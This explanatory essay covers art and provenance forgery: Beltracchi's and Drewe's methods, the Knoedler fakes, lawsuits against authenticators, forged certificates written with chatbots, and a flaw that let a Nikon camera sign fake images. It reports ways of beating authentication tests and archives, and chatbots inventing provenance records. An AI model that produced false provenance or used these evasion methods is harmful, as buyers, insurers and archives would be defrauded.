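Van Meegeren had painted a picture that scholars' theories predicted, whereas Wolfgang Beltracchi, a German forger active until 2010, forged works listed in old catalogues. He specialised in modern artists such as Max Ernst, Fernand Léger and the German Expressionist Heinrich Campendonk. Their early exhibition lists often included works that had since disappeared and left no surviving photograph. Beltracchi painted pictures to fit the titles, so an expert could accept each one as a rediscovered work.

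Beltracchi bought cheap old paintings and reused their canvases. His wife, Helene, said the pictures came from her grandfather, who had supposedly bought them from Alfred Flechtheim, a Jewish dealer who fled Germany in 1933. Flechtheim's business had collapsed and his stock had scattered, so gaps in the records were to be expected. Beltracchi made labels for a "Flechtheim Collection" and stuck them on the backs of the paintings. Helene dressed up as her grandmother and posed in front of some of the fakes for a photograph made to look old.

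In 2006 a Cologne auction house sold *Red Picture with Horses*, supposedly painted by Campendonk in 1914, for almost €2.9 million. The buyer had it tested, and in 2008 the analysis found titanium white, which artists could not buy until about 1920. The label on the painting also looked wrong, and investigators could then look for the same label on other pictures. The forger, Wolfgang Beltracchi, knew the history of titanium white and had meant to avoid it. By his account, he had used a tube of zinc white whose maker had added titanium without listing it.

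In 2011 a court in Cologne convicted Wolfgang Beltracchi of forging 14 paintings, which had sold for about $45 million in total. He was sentenced to six years in prison and his wife, Helene, to four. Investigators suspected he had forged several dozen more, and he has since admitted to forging hundreds, in the styles of about 50 artists.

### What a known test is worth

The solvent test probably did more harm than good in 1937. Van Meegeren had designed his paint to pass it, and passing a test is evidence of authenticity only if forgeries tend to fail.

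Suppose dealers offer 100 newly discovered Vermeers, of which 10 are real. A test passes every real painting and 5% of the fakes. If the forgers don't know about the test, 4 or 5 of the 90 fakes will pass, and a painting that passes has about a 69% chance of being real. If the forgers can run the test themselves and sell only the paintings that pass, all 100 will pass. Each painting then still has a 10% chance of being real, the same as before the test, though the examiner may be more confident in it.

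A forger can know about a test and still fail it. Beltracchi tried to avoid titanium white but failed because of his supplier. A forger could have beaten the lead-210 test, though van Meegeren could not have known he needed to. Keisch and his colleagues measured lead from a sixteenth-century English pipe and found no excess lead-210 left in it. A forger who made his white lead from an old pipe would probably have passed, provided the other ingredients were clean. Keisch and his colleagues warned in their 1967 paper that forgers learn to get round each new method.

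But a forger can prepare only for the tests he knows about when he paints, and the painting stays as he made it. Van Meegeren used Bakelite to get the *Emmaus* past the solvent test, and the resin later helped to convict him. In 1960 Geoffrey Webb, who had worked on recovering looted art, gave the Courtauld Institute in London a copy of Dirck van Baburen's *The Procuress* that he believed van Meegeren had painted. Analysts found no modern pigments in it in 2009, as Winterthur's *Han van Meegeren* reports, but a test in 2011 found Bakelite, which settled the question.

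Re-examination depends on somebody keeping the object, which the Goldsmiths' Company did not do with the silver it seized in the 1890s.

### Dating a speck of paint

Nuclear weapons tests in the 1950s and early 1960s sharply raised the amount of radioactive carbon-14 in the air, and plants absorbed it. Linseed oil pressed from flax grown after the tests therefore contains more carbon-14 than any older oil. A forger who used the correct pigments in 1980 would still have bound them with oil that was recognisably too young.

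Hendriks and colleagues (2019) radiocarbon-dated a village scene with the date 1866 in *Uncovering modern paint forgeries by radiocarbon dating*. They took one canvas fibre and a paint chip weighing less than 200 micrograms, about a hundredth of what the lead-210 test needed. The oil in the paint was from after 1950. The canvas was older, but it could date from any time between the late 1600s and the mid-1900s, because natural carbon-14 levels fluctuated so much in that period, as Lopatka explains in *A speck of paint is enough to spot counterfeit art*. The forger had put new paint on an old canvas, as van Meegeren and Beltracchi did.

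According to Chemistry World's *Dawn of the atomic age helps carbon dating detect forged art*, the experiment was a demonstration, since the team already knew that the forger Robert Trotter had painted the scene. *Exposing modern forgers* (2019) reports that suitable places to sample are hard to find and that the measurement is slow and expensive. Varnish and restoration can also add carbon of a different age.

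This test would have worked on Beltracchi's paintings if he used fresh oil, but it would probably not have caught van Meegeren. He worked before the bombs, and oil from 1937 falls within the same blurred period as the village scene's canvas. A modern forger could presumably pass the test by using paint from a tube sealed before 1950.

Even when the canvas has not been reused, it is weaker evidence of a painting's date than the oil in the paint. Brock, Eastaugh and colleagues (2018) note in *Bomb-pulse radiocarbon dating of modern paintings on canvas* that several years usually pass between the harvest of the plant fibres and the finished picture. Dating the canvas can therefore show that a painting is younger than its owner says, but it cannot confirm the claimed age.

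Newer methods date the carbon in the pigment itself. White lead is mostly lead carbonate, and in the traditional process its carbon came from fermenting dung or bark. *Radiocarbon dating of lead white* reports using both this pigment and the binder to date painted stone sculptures, and identifying some paint layers that were not original. If examiners can do the same for canvases, they could also catch the forger who takes his lead from an old pipe. The lead would look old, but he would have to add carbon to turn it into pigment. Carbon dioxide from a modern fermentation would contain carbon-14 from the bomb tests, and carbon dioxide from burning coal would contain almost no carbon-14 and make the pigment look impossibly old.

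Other researchers use the stable isotopes of lead, whose proportions vary from one mine to another. A team led from VU Amsterdam compared white lead from eight undisputed Vermeers with samples whose origin was less certain. Like the wine databank, this method depends on the quality of its reference samples.

These methods don't help much when the other possible painter worked beside the artist. In October 2022 the National Gallery of Art in Washington announced, after a technical study, that an associate of Vermeer had painted its *Girl with a Flute*. The Rijksmuseum disagreed and showed the picture as a Vermeer in 2023.

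### The forgeries nobody has caught

All the forgers in this section were eventually caught, so their cases may make experts and laboratories look better at detecting fakes than they are. A forger who made good fakes and kept quiet would not appear in these sources.

Confessions help a little, because they reveal fakes that examiners had missed. Van Meegeren named eight pictures he had sold, and no museum or court had rejected any of them before he spoke. If Beltracchi really made at least 200 fakes, the 14 in his trial were at most 7% of them, though a forger has reason to exaggerate. Both men might have gone on much longer without one piece of bad luck each. Van Meegeren's was a sale to Göring, and Beltracchi's was a mislabelled tube of paint.

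Museums have also found fakes that had hung on their walls for decades. The National Gallery of Art received two supposed Vermeers in 1937, *The Lacemaker* and *The Smiling Girl*, and rejected them only in the 1980s. Both date from about 1925, and The Art Newspaper (2022) calls them crude. The Metropolitan Museum in New York has a similar picture, which the collector Jules Bache bought as a Vermeer for $134,800 in 1928. These fakes were not especially skilful, which suggests that better ones could easily have lasted as long.

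None of this evidence shows how common such forgeries are. To estimate that, a museum would have to test paintings chosen at random instead of those that already look suspicious. If it radiocarbon-dated the oil in 60 randomly chosen paintings and found no modern oil, it could be fairly sure that under 5% of its collection was fakes of the kind the test detects, because at a rate of 5%, a sample of 60 would have less than a one in twenty chance of missing them all. The survey would not detect fakes from before 1950, such as van Meegeren's. Owners have little reason to pay for it, since a bad result could cost them most of a painting's value.

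## Forged ownership records and compromised authenticators in the art trade

Few owners pay to test their paintings, so most buyers rely on ownership records and expert opinion. In London, John Drewe forged records for about 200 fakes and planted some of them in museum archives. In New York, the Knoedler gallery sold 32 fakes that had almost no ownership records, because buyers trusted the gallery. Scholars who doubted a painting often kept quiet because owners had begun suing over unwelcome opinions.

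### John Drewe's paperwork

In 1986 Drewe saw an advertisement in the magazine *Private Eye* in which John Myatt, a hard-up art teacher, offered to paint "genuine fakes" for £150. The fraud grew from that advertisement, according to Bailey's *The biggest contemporary art fraud of the century* (1999). Myatt painted in the manner of modern artists such as Alberto Giacometti, Ben Nicholson and Graham Sutherland, and Drewe paid him about £250 a picture. Myatt used household emulsion and lubricating jelly, according to The Independent's *Art fake 'genius' gets six years*, so a paint analysis would probably have exposed him.

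Drewe concentrated on forging the provenance of Myatt's paintings. Beth Houghton, then head of the Tate's library and archive, explains his method in *Art libraries as a source of false provenance* (2003). He would ask an archive for a photocopy of an old dealer's bill, as readers were entitled to do. He then typed a record of the sale of Myatt's painting on a typewriter of the right age, pasted it under the dealer's letterhead, sometimes with the archive's stamp, and photocopied the result. The buyer received what looked like a copy of a document in a national collection.

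A call to the archive could have exposed that trick, so Drewe also put forgeries into the archives. He first offered the Tate a painting by Roger Bissière. According to Bailey (1998), in *Exploitation of the Tate Archives*, a Tate curator testified that the gallery declined it after inquiries with the artist's family raised doubts. Houghton writes instead that the painting wasn't good enough. The Tate then accepted £20,000 from Drewe towards cataloguing its archive, and wrote that it was "bowled over". Houghton presumes Drewe wanted special treatment and faster cataloguing of the papers he needed.

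In 1991 Drewe worked through the Tate's records of two defunct London galleries, the Hanover and the O'Hana. Somehow he got a photograph of a fake Giacometti into a bound album of works that the Hanover had handled in the 1950s. He also replaced at least two exhibition catalogues in the Tate's library, and at least one in the National Art Library at the Victoria and Albert Museum, with his own forgeries. Houghton points out that librarians watch for theft but seldom for readers adding material. At the Tate, a member of staff sat a few feet from at most five readers, and Houghton still finds it baffling that nobody noticed.

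Most modern paintings have no register, so buyers rely on records such as dealers' stock books and exhibition lists. Drewe had falsified these records, so checking them did not protect buyers. In June 1993 the auction house Phillips sold a fake Nicholson gouache of a cockerel to a Leeds doctor for £4,234. *The Modernist fakes mountain* (The Art Newspaper, 1999) reports that the catalogue described it as "Recorded in the Tate Gallery records".

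Drewe also obtained fake documentation from outside the archives. He tricked a Catholic order, the Servites, into supplying a false history for several "Sutherland" crucifixions. An American collector paid $175,000 for a "Giacometti" nude, and Drewe steered him to Art Research Associates, a firm Drewe had invented, which authenticated the painting for a fee.

The documents also swayed people who could judge the paintings. Houghton mentions a Nicholson expert who doubted one picture but, when he saw the papers, decided he must be mistaken. Sir Alan Bowness, a former director of the Tate, accepted some of the false Nicholsons, then in 1996 declared another a fake.

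### The second copy

The Tate's archivist, Jennifer Booth, began to suspect Drewe when people asked her to confirm that documents shown to dealers were copies of originals in her archive, and she couldn't find the originals. At first she thought they had been misfiled or stolen, and later that they had never been there. She reported her suspicions, but nobody acted because no firm evidence connected Drewe with the forgeries.

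Some of the firm evidence came from the National Art Library, which turned out to own a second copy of a 1950s catalogue that Drewe had replaced with a forgery. The genuine copy listed one Giacometti and had no pictures, while Drewe's listed three and illustrated one of Myatt's forgeries, according to the V&A's *From Artifice to Artefact* (2016). Drewe had rusted the staples and stained the pages convincingly, but he didn't know there was another copy to replace.

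On 15 February 1999 a London court sentenced Drewe to six years in prison. Myatt, who had confessed and testified for the prosecution, got one year. The jury considered only nine paintings, but police believed the pair had put about 200 on the market. Detectives had traced about 60 of them by then, and in 2016 the museum still counted only about 70 as recovered.

Police thought Drewe had made at least £1 million, while The Independent reported up to £2 million. Even the lower sum works out at £5,000 a painting, twenty times what he paid Myatt. The Art Newspaper listed 30 suspect works sold at auction, 23 of them for less than £10,000. Like the Georgian spoons that English forgers preferred, these works were too cheap for most buyers to investigate.

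### Knoedler's anonymous collector

Knoedler, founded in 1846, was one of New York's most respected galleries. In the mid-1990s an employee introduced its president, Ann Freedman, to Glafira Rosales, a Long Island dealer who was selling paintings attributed to Mark Rothko, Jackson Pollock and other Abstract Expressionists. Paul Gardephe, the federal judge who heard two buyers' lawsuits, set out the evidence in *De Sole et al v. Knoedler Gallery, LLC et al* (2015). Freedman testified that she saw no reason to look into Rosales's background, because someone she knew very well had introduced them.

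Rosales said that most of the paintings came from a collector whom the gallery called "Mr. X". He had supposedly bought them from the artists for cash, and his son now wanted to sell them anonymously. There were no receipts, and Rosales said the family had thrown out his letters. In fact Pei Shen Qian, a painter in Queens, had made all the paintings, and Rosales's companion had treated them to look old.

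Rosales pleaded guilty in September 2013. She had sold more than 60 fakes to two galleries, which paid her about $33.2 million and resold them for more than $80 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Art Dealer Pleads Guilty In Manhattan Federal Court*). Knoedler made almost $70 million of those sales (Gilbert, 2016, *Parties settle in Knoedler case*).

The story of Mr. X changed after it was checked. At first, his adviser was said to be the painter Alfonso Ossorio. In 2001 a collector named Jack Levy bought a "Pollock" for $2 million on condition that the International Foundation for Art Research, a body that examines disputed works, gave it a favourable review. In October 2003 the foundation reported that it had found no link between the painting and Pollock or Ossorio, and that the materials showed "disturbing" differences from those in a genuine Pollock of the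 same year. Knoedler refunded the $2 million. The next month, Freedman testified, Rosales told her that the adviser had been David Herbert, a dealer who had died in 1995. The gallery's researchers found no evidence for that either, but Knoedler still named Herbert in its account of the paintings' history.

In 2005 the gallery asked Rosales to sign a statement that the owner guaranteed the works' authenticity. She refused, so the gallery deleted that clause from the form.

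### Eleven experts who had "viewed" it

In late 2004 Domenico De Sole, a fashion executive, and his wife Eleanore agreed to buy a "Rothko" from Knoedler for $8.3 million. The gallery had paid Rosales $950,000 for it. De Sole asked Freedman to put what she had told them in writing. In her letter she guaranteed that the painting was authentic and named eleven specialists who had "viewed" it, including the artist's son. Eleanore De Sole took this to mean that the specialists thought it was real.

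Silence from eleven experts is strong evidence that a painting is real only if somebody asked them about it and they were willing to answer. If each then had an independent 50% chance of objecting to a fake, the chance that none would object would be about 1 in 2,000. But nearly all of the eleven testified that they don't authenticate paintings, and many said that Freedman had never asked them to. Jack Flam, a specialist in Robert Motherwell, was surprised to find his name on the list. David Anfam, who wrote the standard catalogue of Rothko's paintings, testified that he had never seen the De Soles' picture.

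Experts who did form a view often relied on someone else's. Anfam remarked of another Rosales painting that the Fondation Beyeler, a Swiss museum, would surely not have exhibited it if it had doubts. Laili Nasr, who worked on the Rothko catalogue at the National Gallery of Art, wrote that she intended to include the De Soles' painting in a supplement. She later testified that "Everyone had full trust in Knoedler and Ann Freedman". Knoedler could then present the museum exhibitions and the planned catalogue entry to buyers as if they were independent checks. Gardephe wrote that the exhibitions helped build "a façade of credibility".

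### Laboratory findings and profits

In December 2007 and January 2008 the Dedalus Foundation, which is responsible for the catalogue of Motherwell's work, told Freedman that it believed seven of Rosales's Motherwells were forgeries. Knoedler hired a conservation scientist, James Martin, to test two of them. His draft report in October 2008 described pigments that didn't exist until ten years after the dates on the paintings, and scratches that suggested someone had used an electric sander. Martin later testified that Knoedler had asked him to delete many of his most relevant conclusions.

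When the De Soles had their "Rothko" tested, the analysts found an acrylic paint that did not appear in Rothko's work until nearly a decade after 1956, the painting's supposed date. Stephen Polcari, an art historian whom Knoedler had engaged to research the collection, replied that manufacturers gave some artists paints before they went on sale. National Law Review notes that he never showed that this applied to the materials in question. His explanation is possible for one painting, but analysts found historically wrong materials in 14 of the 16 Rosales paintings they tested, so the same unlikely event would have to have happened 14 times, with several different artists.

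Knoedler had a strong financial reason to accept such excuses. A forensic accountant testified that without Rosales's paintings the gallery would have lost $3.2 million between 1994 and 2011. Freedman's share of the profits on them was $10.4 million, on top of an average salary of $300,000. The gallery's owner raised Freedman's share of its profits several times, from 10% in the 1990s to 30% in April 2008, a few months after the Dedalus Foundation's warning. After Knoedler stopped selling the paintings, it lost about $2.3 million in 2009 and $1.6 million in 2010, and it closed in November 2011. Almost all the paintings supposedly came from the same hidden collector, so admitting that one was fake would have cast doubt on the rest and given every buyer a reason to ask for a refund.

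Freedman and the gallery denied knowing that the works were fakes. She pointed out that she had bought three of them herself, including a "Pollock" for $280,000. Gardephe answered that Knoedler was regularly doubling its money on Rosales's paintings at the time, so she may have seen her purchases as a good investment. He decided that a jury should hear the fraud claims. The De Soles settled with Freedman and the gallery in February 2016, before she testified, so the jury never ruled on what she knew.

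### What an honest opinion costs

The De Soles bought their painting fourteen months after the International Foundation for Art Research had rejected Levy's "Pollock", but they had no way of finding out about the rejection. According to *What we learned from the Knoedler fakes scandal* (Gilbert and Glass, 2016), the foundation had given its report to Knoedler and the owner, and the report became public only through lawsuits almost a decade later. The foundation's director said she hadn't thought the case especially interesting, because she didn't know the gallery had many paintings from the same source.

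Some dealers would like a database of doubtful works, as there is for stolen ones. The foundation's director objected that some opinions come from people with poor qualifications. Martin worried that detailed reports would teach forgers what to avoid. A list that gave only the work, the date and the fact that someone had doubted it would address Martin's worry but not the director's objection.

The larger obstacle is that calling a painting fake can be expensive. Flam, president of the Dedalus Foundation, has pointed out that in the United States anyone can call a painting genuine with little legal risk, while a scholar who calls it false may face a lawsuit even if the opinion is correct and given for free. Suppose 1 negative opinion in 50 leads to a suit that costs $500,000 to defend. Each negative opinion then costs the scholar $10,000 on average, even if she wins every suit. If seven out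 of ten scholars doubt a fake, the buyer may hear only from the other three.

Experts who praise a work can be sued for it. A casino billionaire sued Oliver Wick, one of the eleven people on Freedman's list, over a fake Rothko, and the case was settled in 2017. But owners have also sued authentication boards for rejecting paintings, often enough to close several of them, whereas Parliament had made the Goldsmiths' Company liable for passing bad silver.

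The Andy Warhol Art Authentication Board, which the artist's foundation set up in 1995, was the best-known board of its kind. It twice rejected a self-portrait owned by Joe Simon-Whelan, a film producer. In July 2007 he sued for more than $20 million, alleging that the board and the foundation illegally controlled the Warhol market, according to The Art Newspaper's *Warhol board faces threat of class action*. Owners sued even though they had to sign an agreement to accept the board's decisions before it would look at their works.

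The Andy Warhol Foundation spent over $7 million successfully defending itself against Simon-Whelan, and in October 2011 it announced that its authentication board would close, according to Center for Art Law's *Will the Real Andy Warhol Please Stand Up* (2011). The foundation's head, Joel Wachs, told Fortune (2015) that the bill had reached $7 million in one year. *Andy Warhol Art Authentication Board*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, quotes him as counting about ten lawsuits over the board's lifetime, all of which it won, at a cost of at least $10 million.

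These figures overstate what the foundation lost. Its insurer at first refused to pay but later agreed to a settlement worth an estimated $6.6 million, according to Center for Art Law's *Warhol Foundation Wins $6.6 Million Insurance Payment After Six Years*. If the $10 million total is right, the foundation still lost about $3.4 million. The payment came long after the board had closed, and a scholar working alone probably would not have such a policy or be able to wait years for the money.

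The committee that authenticated Jean-Michel Basquiat's work closed in 2012. An owner who had paid more than $1.3 million for *Fuego Flores* had sued it for up to $5 million because it declined to declare the painting genuine. The court dismissed the suit, and the painting was eventually accepted as authentic, according to Center for Art Law's *Authentication Committees Disband* (2013).

The Knoedler case made scholars even more cautious. For *AbEx fakes scandal silences the experts*, Pes and Stoilas (2013) contacted more than 60 people about the case, and most would not speak even off the record. One expert explained that if he called a painting plausible but its history absurd, people would repeat only the first half. With the boards gone, buyers rely more on catalogues raisonnés, the scholarly lists of everything an artist made, which exposes the scholars who write them to the same pressure.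 The Art Newspaper reports that Stephen Foster, who studies Franz Kline, avoids calling his survey a catalogue raisonné.

### Should the law protect authenticators?

New York legislators have been considering a bill to protect authenticators since their 2013–14 session. The latest version, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S1381* (2025), would require an owner who sued an authenticator to state the facts in detail and prove the case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil suits. An authenticator who won could recover legal fees.

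The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill by 61 votes to 1 in June 2015, but the Assembly did not pass it. Legislators had already weakened that version by letting judges decide whether to award fees (Halperin, 2015, *New York bill to protect art experts from lawsuits*). Sponsors have reintroduced the bill in every session since, and it went back to a Senate committee on 7 January 2026, according to BillTrack50.

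The New York City Bar's *Re-incentivize Art Authenticators and Restore Integrity to Art Transactions in New York* argues that lawsuits have raised insurance costs and driven people out of the field. Flam believes that if experts could exchange opinions freely, a fraud on Knoedler's scale would come to light much sooner. While investigating the Motherwells, he learned that experts on other artists also suspected Knoedler's paintings, but only one came forward willingly.

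Some lawmakers object that doctors also give expert opinions and get no special protection. Peter Stern, a lawyer who advises scholars, says he doesn't know of any reputable expert who has lost such a suit in the United States. This is a better argument against the higher standard of proof, which would mainly help experts who already win, than against the right to recover fees. The Warhol board won its cases, but the cost still helped to close it.

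The more serious objection is that an authenticator may have a financial interest in its decisions. The Warhol Foundation owned and sold Warhols while the board it had created decided which others were genuine. Simon-Whelan said this gave the board a reason to reject paintings, since accepting fewer works could raise prices. Wachs replied that nobody had ever proved such accusations in court. Still, when the board closed, Stoilas and Burns (2011) wrote in *Warhol board bites the dust* that few would mourn it.

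The New York bill only partly addresses this objection. It denies protection to anyone with a financial interest in the work under review or its sale, which would exclude a dealer like Knoedler. But it seems to protect a foundation that owns many other works by the same artist. It also allows authenticators to take a fee for their opinion, so an art historian on a gallery's payroll might qualify. A tighter rule on conflicts of interest would make the case for covering honest scholars' legal costs much stronger.

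### Certificates written by language models

Drewe needed letterheads, an old typewriter and a reader's ticket to forge ownership records, but a forger can now ask a chatbot to produce simpler paperwork. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that people were using language models to forge invoices, valuations, provenance documents and certificates of authenticity. Its main source was Olivia Eccleston, a fine art broker at the insurer Marsh. *AI Is a Godsend for Criminals Forging Fake Art* (Wilkins) quotes her at length.

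A loss adjuster, who assesses insurance claims, received dozens of certificates for a collection of decorative paintings. The certificates looked convincing, but the adjuster concluded that the whole collection was fake. According to ForkLog's *AI Utilised for Forging Art Documentation*, the adjuster noticed that they all had the same description. Wilkins instead mentions clues in the metadata. Both accounts could be right if the repeated text was in a description field of the files.

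The mistake resembles those of Victorian silver forgers who paired makers with impossible dates. A more careful claimant could easily avoid it by asking for a different description each time. Insurers could look for similar wording across many claims, but that would catch only forgers who reuse their text.

Other owners did not intend to deceive anyone. They had asked an AI system to find their painting in reference databases and believed the results it invented. A researcher at the art research firm Flynn and Giovani told the Financial Times that a model given enough information "will guess something". Such an owner can sincerely pass on a false history, so an insurer or dealer cannot tell whether the history is true by judging the seller's honesty.

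Checking the source would expose many of these inventions. If a model makes up a page in a 1958 exhibition catalogue, a librarian can open the catalogue and see that the page isn't there. To pass that check, the chatbot's user would still have to get a forgery onto the shelf, as Drewe did. The Center for Art Law's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in Art Authentication* (2025) treats AI as an aid to provenance research, scientific analysis and expert judgement, and warns against using it as a substitute for them. But checking sources takes a researcher's time, and few people will pay for that on a decorative painting. It also can't refute a story like Mr. X's, in which the records were supposedly thrown away.

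Nobody seems to have published a figure for how common AI-written art documents were in 2025 or 2026. The Financial Times's evidence came from a few people in insurance and art research, who see more suspicious cases than most people do. Forgery on Drewe's scale continues. In April 2026, two people pleaded guilty in Brooklyn to a scheme involving more than 200 counterfeit works attributed to artists including Warhol, Picasso and Banksy (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, *Two Individuals Plead Guilty to Prolific Counterfeit Art Scheme*, 2026). That figure counts artworks, so it can't show whether language models have increased the number of false documents.

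Grace Best-Devereux, a claims adjuster at the firm Sedgwick, said she might soon be unable to tell from a document's wording that it needed investigating. Adjusters would then have to choose which documents to check in some other way, such as by the value of the claim or at random.

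## Signed photographs and the Nikon certificate failure

John Drewe could invent histories for Myatt's paintings because buyers had no record of where they really came from. Camera makers and software companies now want each photograph to carry such a record from the moment of capture. Their standard, Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. In September 2025, a week after Nikon added the feature to one of its cameras, a photographer showed that he could make the camera sign a picture it had not taken.

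### What goes into a credential

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded bridge with a camera that supports the standard. The camera first writes a set of statements about the picture, called assertions (C2PA, 2025). The standard defines twenty kinds, covering such things as the time of capture and the camera's settings, but requires only two. One lists what somebody did to the file, such as creating, editing or publishing it. The other binds the statements to the picture.

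The binding uses a hash, a short string of characters that a fixed formula calculates from the image data. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing one pixel gives a completely different hash. A common formula has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, roughly 1 followed by 77 zeros, so a forger can't find a second picture with the same hash by trial and error.

The camera then uses a private key, a secret number stored inside it, to sign the statements and the hash together. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key produced the signature, but can't use the public key to make new signatures.

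A stranger checking a photograph still has to know whose key signed it. The signature comes with a certificate, a file in which a certification authority confirms whose public key it is. Web browsers use the same type of certificate to recognise a bank's site. C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities it accepts, so a forger who sets up his own authority and certifies himself will fail the check. The list covers authorities, not individual pictures, so it is more like the assay offices' list of sponsors' marks than India's register of numbered rings.

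An independent authority can add a timestamp, which proves that the picture and its credential existed by a certain time. Without a timestamp, the credential becomes invalid when the camera's certificate expires. If the camera is offline, the photographer can add a timestamp later, provided the certificate is still valid.

If a newspaper crops the picture, the hash will no longer match. Editing software that supports the standard therefore writes a new credential, which records the crop and includes the earlier credential as the picture's "parent". Software that doesn't support the standard breaks this chain of credentials. A later editor can start a new chain, but it will lack the earlier history.

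### What a valid credential proves

A verifier's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature and follows the certificate back to the trust list. These checks stop some attacks that worked on silver and gold, but not all of them:

| What a forger does | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|
| Changes one pixel | The hash doesn't match |
| Moves the credential to another picture | The hash doesn't match |
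| Changes the recorded time | The signature doesn't match |
| Signs a fake with a home-made certificate | The certificate doesn't lead to the trust list |
| Gets a genuine camera to sign a fake | Nothing wrong |
| Deletes the credential | Nothing to check |

The second row is an advance over hallmarks because a copied credential works only on an exact copy of its own picture. Duty dodgers could solder an old hallmark into a new coffee pot, and an engraver can copy a genuine Indian hallmark code onto a hundred rings.

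A valid credential proves who signed its statements about a picture and that nobody has changed either since. It doesn't prove that the statements are true, and C2PA doesn't promise that it does. The assay office tests silver before marking it, but nobody tests the scene in front of a camera. English law also stops manufacturers from hallmarking their own goods, whereas a camera certifies its own pictures while held by the person who may want to cheat.

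### The Nikon Z6 III

Nikon released version 2.00 of the Z6 III camera's internal software on 27 August 2025. The update made the Z6 III the first Nikon product to support the company's Authenticity Service, which adds Content Credentials to photographs. Nikon aimed the service mainly at news organizations and others who need a high level of trust.

The photographer Adam Horshack found the flaw in the Z6 III's multiple exposure mode, a feature unrelated to security. The mode blends two or more shots into one picture, and the photographer can use a raw file already on the memory card as the first shot. A raw file holds the sensor's data before the camera turns it into an ordinary picture. The camera accepted any valid Z6 III raw file, including one from a different camera.

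Horshack describes the test in Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025). He had two Z6 IIIs and enabled credentials on only one. With the other, he photographed a graphic he had made in Photoshop that read "Hacked by Horshack". He moved the memory card to the camera with credentials, selected that file as the first exposure, and took the second with the lens cap on.

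He had set the blending mode to "Light", which keeps the brighter of the two values at each point. The second frame was black, so the result was identical to the first picture. The camera signed it, and an online checking tool run by the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes the standard, accepted it.

This first fake was still a photograph of a screen, which Horshack could have taken with the signing camera itself. But he predicted that the camera would also sign an image that had never been in front of a lens, and a few weeks later he proved it. He wrote a program that encodes an ordinary image file in Nikon's raw format, and put the result into a raw file from his second camera. The signing camera then certified an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. According to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*, the data was an exact digital copy of the source,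 so the picture had none of the glare or screen pattern that can expose a photographed monitor. Its colours were wrong, but Horshack attributed that to a crude conversion step he hadn't had time to improve.

He demonstrated the fraud without breaking the cryptography or extracting the camera's key. It most resembles what the goldsmith Paul de Lamerie did in 1715, when he had other men's plate hallmarked as his own.

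The flaw would also have been cheap to exploit. The Z6 III cost about $2,700 at the time, and Horshack planned to release his program for free. With the camera, the program and a raw file from another Z6 III, a forger would have needed only a little time to make each fake.

### Suspension and revocation

Horshack's report appeared on 3 September, seven days after the release. Nikon told PetaPixel that it was investigating (*Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*). It confirmed the problem on 4 September and had suspended the service by the next day, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025).

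The suspension only stopped photographers from installing new certificates. Cameras that already had one could still sign pictures, including fakes, until their owners connected them to Nikon's online service, which would remove the certificate. Nikon therefore emailed its registered users later in September that it would invalidate every certificate it had loaded onto a camera since the launch. The pictures' credentials were "no longer valid" and could not "be used as proof of provenance".

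Nikon withdrew all the certificates, including those of honest photographers, because it could not tell which signed images were fake. A signed fake passed the same checks as a signed photograph. When the Goldsmiths' committee finds a false hallmark, by contrast, the assay office strikes it out on that one piece of silver.

Revoking the certificates did not stop the fakes from passing. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* reports that Horshack and others found online tools still accepting pictures signed with revoked certificates. The software could check for revocation but didn't by default. When Horshack forced the check, his fakes failed.

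### Why revocation is hard to enforce

A verifier can check whether a certificate has been revoked by querying the certification authority's server, or by reading a response that the signer obtained from the server and stored in the file. C2PA recommends storing the response. But a camera on a riverbank may have no connection, and a response it obtained on 1 September would still have been "good", because Nikon had not yet revoked anything. A forger won't replace that response with a later one that shows the revocation.

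So the verifier has to check online whether the certificate has been revoked. The check is slow, fails when the server is down, and reveals to the certification authority that somebody is looking at a picture from a particular signer. These are reasonable grounds for leaving it off, but revocation has little effect if most tools do so.

Horshack asked the developers of c2patool, a widely used checking program, to turn the check on by default. More than a year later, the available software still varies:

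- The code in Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.85.2*, a 2026 version of the main open-source library, can ask the authority's server, but only if its settings allow it to go online.
- The verifier in Docs.rs' *encypher-c2pa 1.0.0* never goes online, and reads only the answer stored in the file. Its documentation states this openly, and adds that the default check proves only that the file is intact.
- A library from Google treats a credential as revoked if even one answer is "revoked", according to the code in Google's *ocsp verifier*.

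Two people could therefore check the pug with different programs and get different results. The tools have other weaknesses. In November 2026, developers fixed four verification errors in an add-on for the website-building system Drupal, but TheDropTimes' *Drupal Content Credentials Alpha 2 Tightens C2PA Verification but Leaves Trust Gaps* (2026) reports that important limitations remain.

The C2PA standard provides for revoking certificates, so *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle*, a column in the German technology publication Heise, was too harsh in suspecting that it had no plan for recalling them. The column's proposal that camera makers test each other's software before release would have addressed the cause more directly. *Content Inauthentication*, on the Nikon user site Zsystemuser, also faults Nikon's testing and notes that the company gave photographers early versions of an older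 camera, the Z9, before its release.

The camera looks simple to fix, since it could refuse to sign multiple exposures or refuse to include a first shot that has no valid credential of its own. But Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) reported that the service was still disabled in August 2026, and on 2 December 2026 Stout, in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*, wrote that it had "yet to return". Neither gives a reason for the delay. Perhaps Nikon doesn't want to issue new certificates while many verifiers would ignore a second revocation.

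There is no public evidence that anyone used the flaw to deceive. According to Heise's column, the damage was probably minor, mainly because few people were using credentials yet. It also helped that Horshack published his method, whereas most forgers in the silver trade kept theirs secret for years.

### Security levels and signing in the sensor

C2PA released version 2.3 of its specification in January 2026 and has since released version 2.4. A specification can't guarantee that a particular camera follows it safely, so C2PA also runs a conformance programme. Manufacturers sign a legal agreement and submit evidence of their product's security, and C2PA publishes a list of the products that pass. The certificate records the product's security level, which verifiers can take into account.

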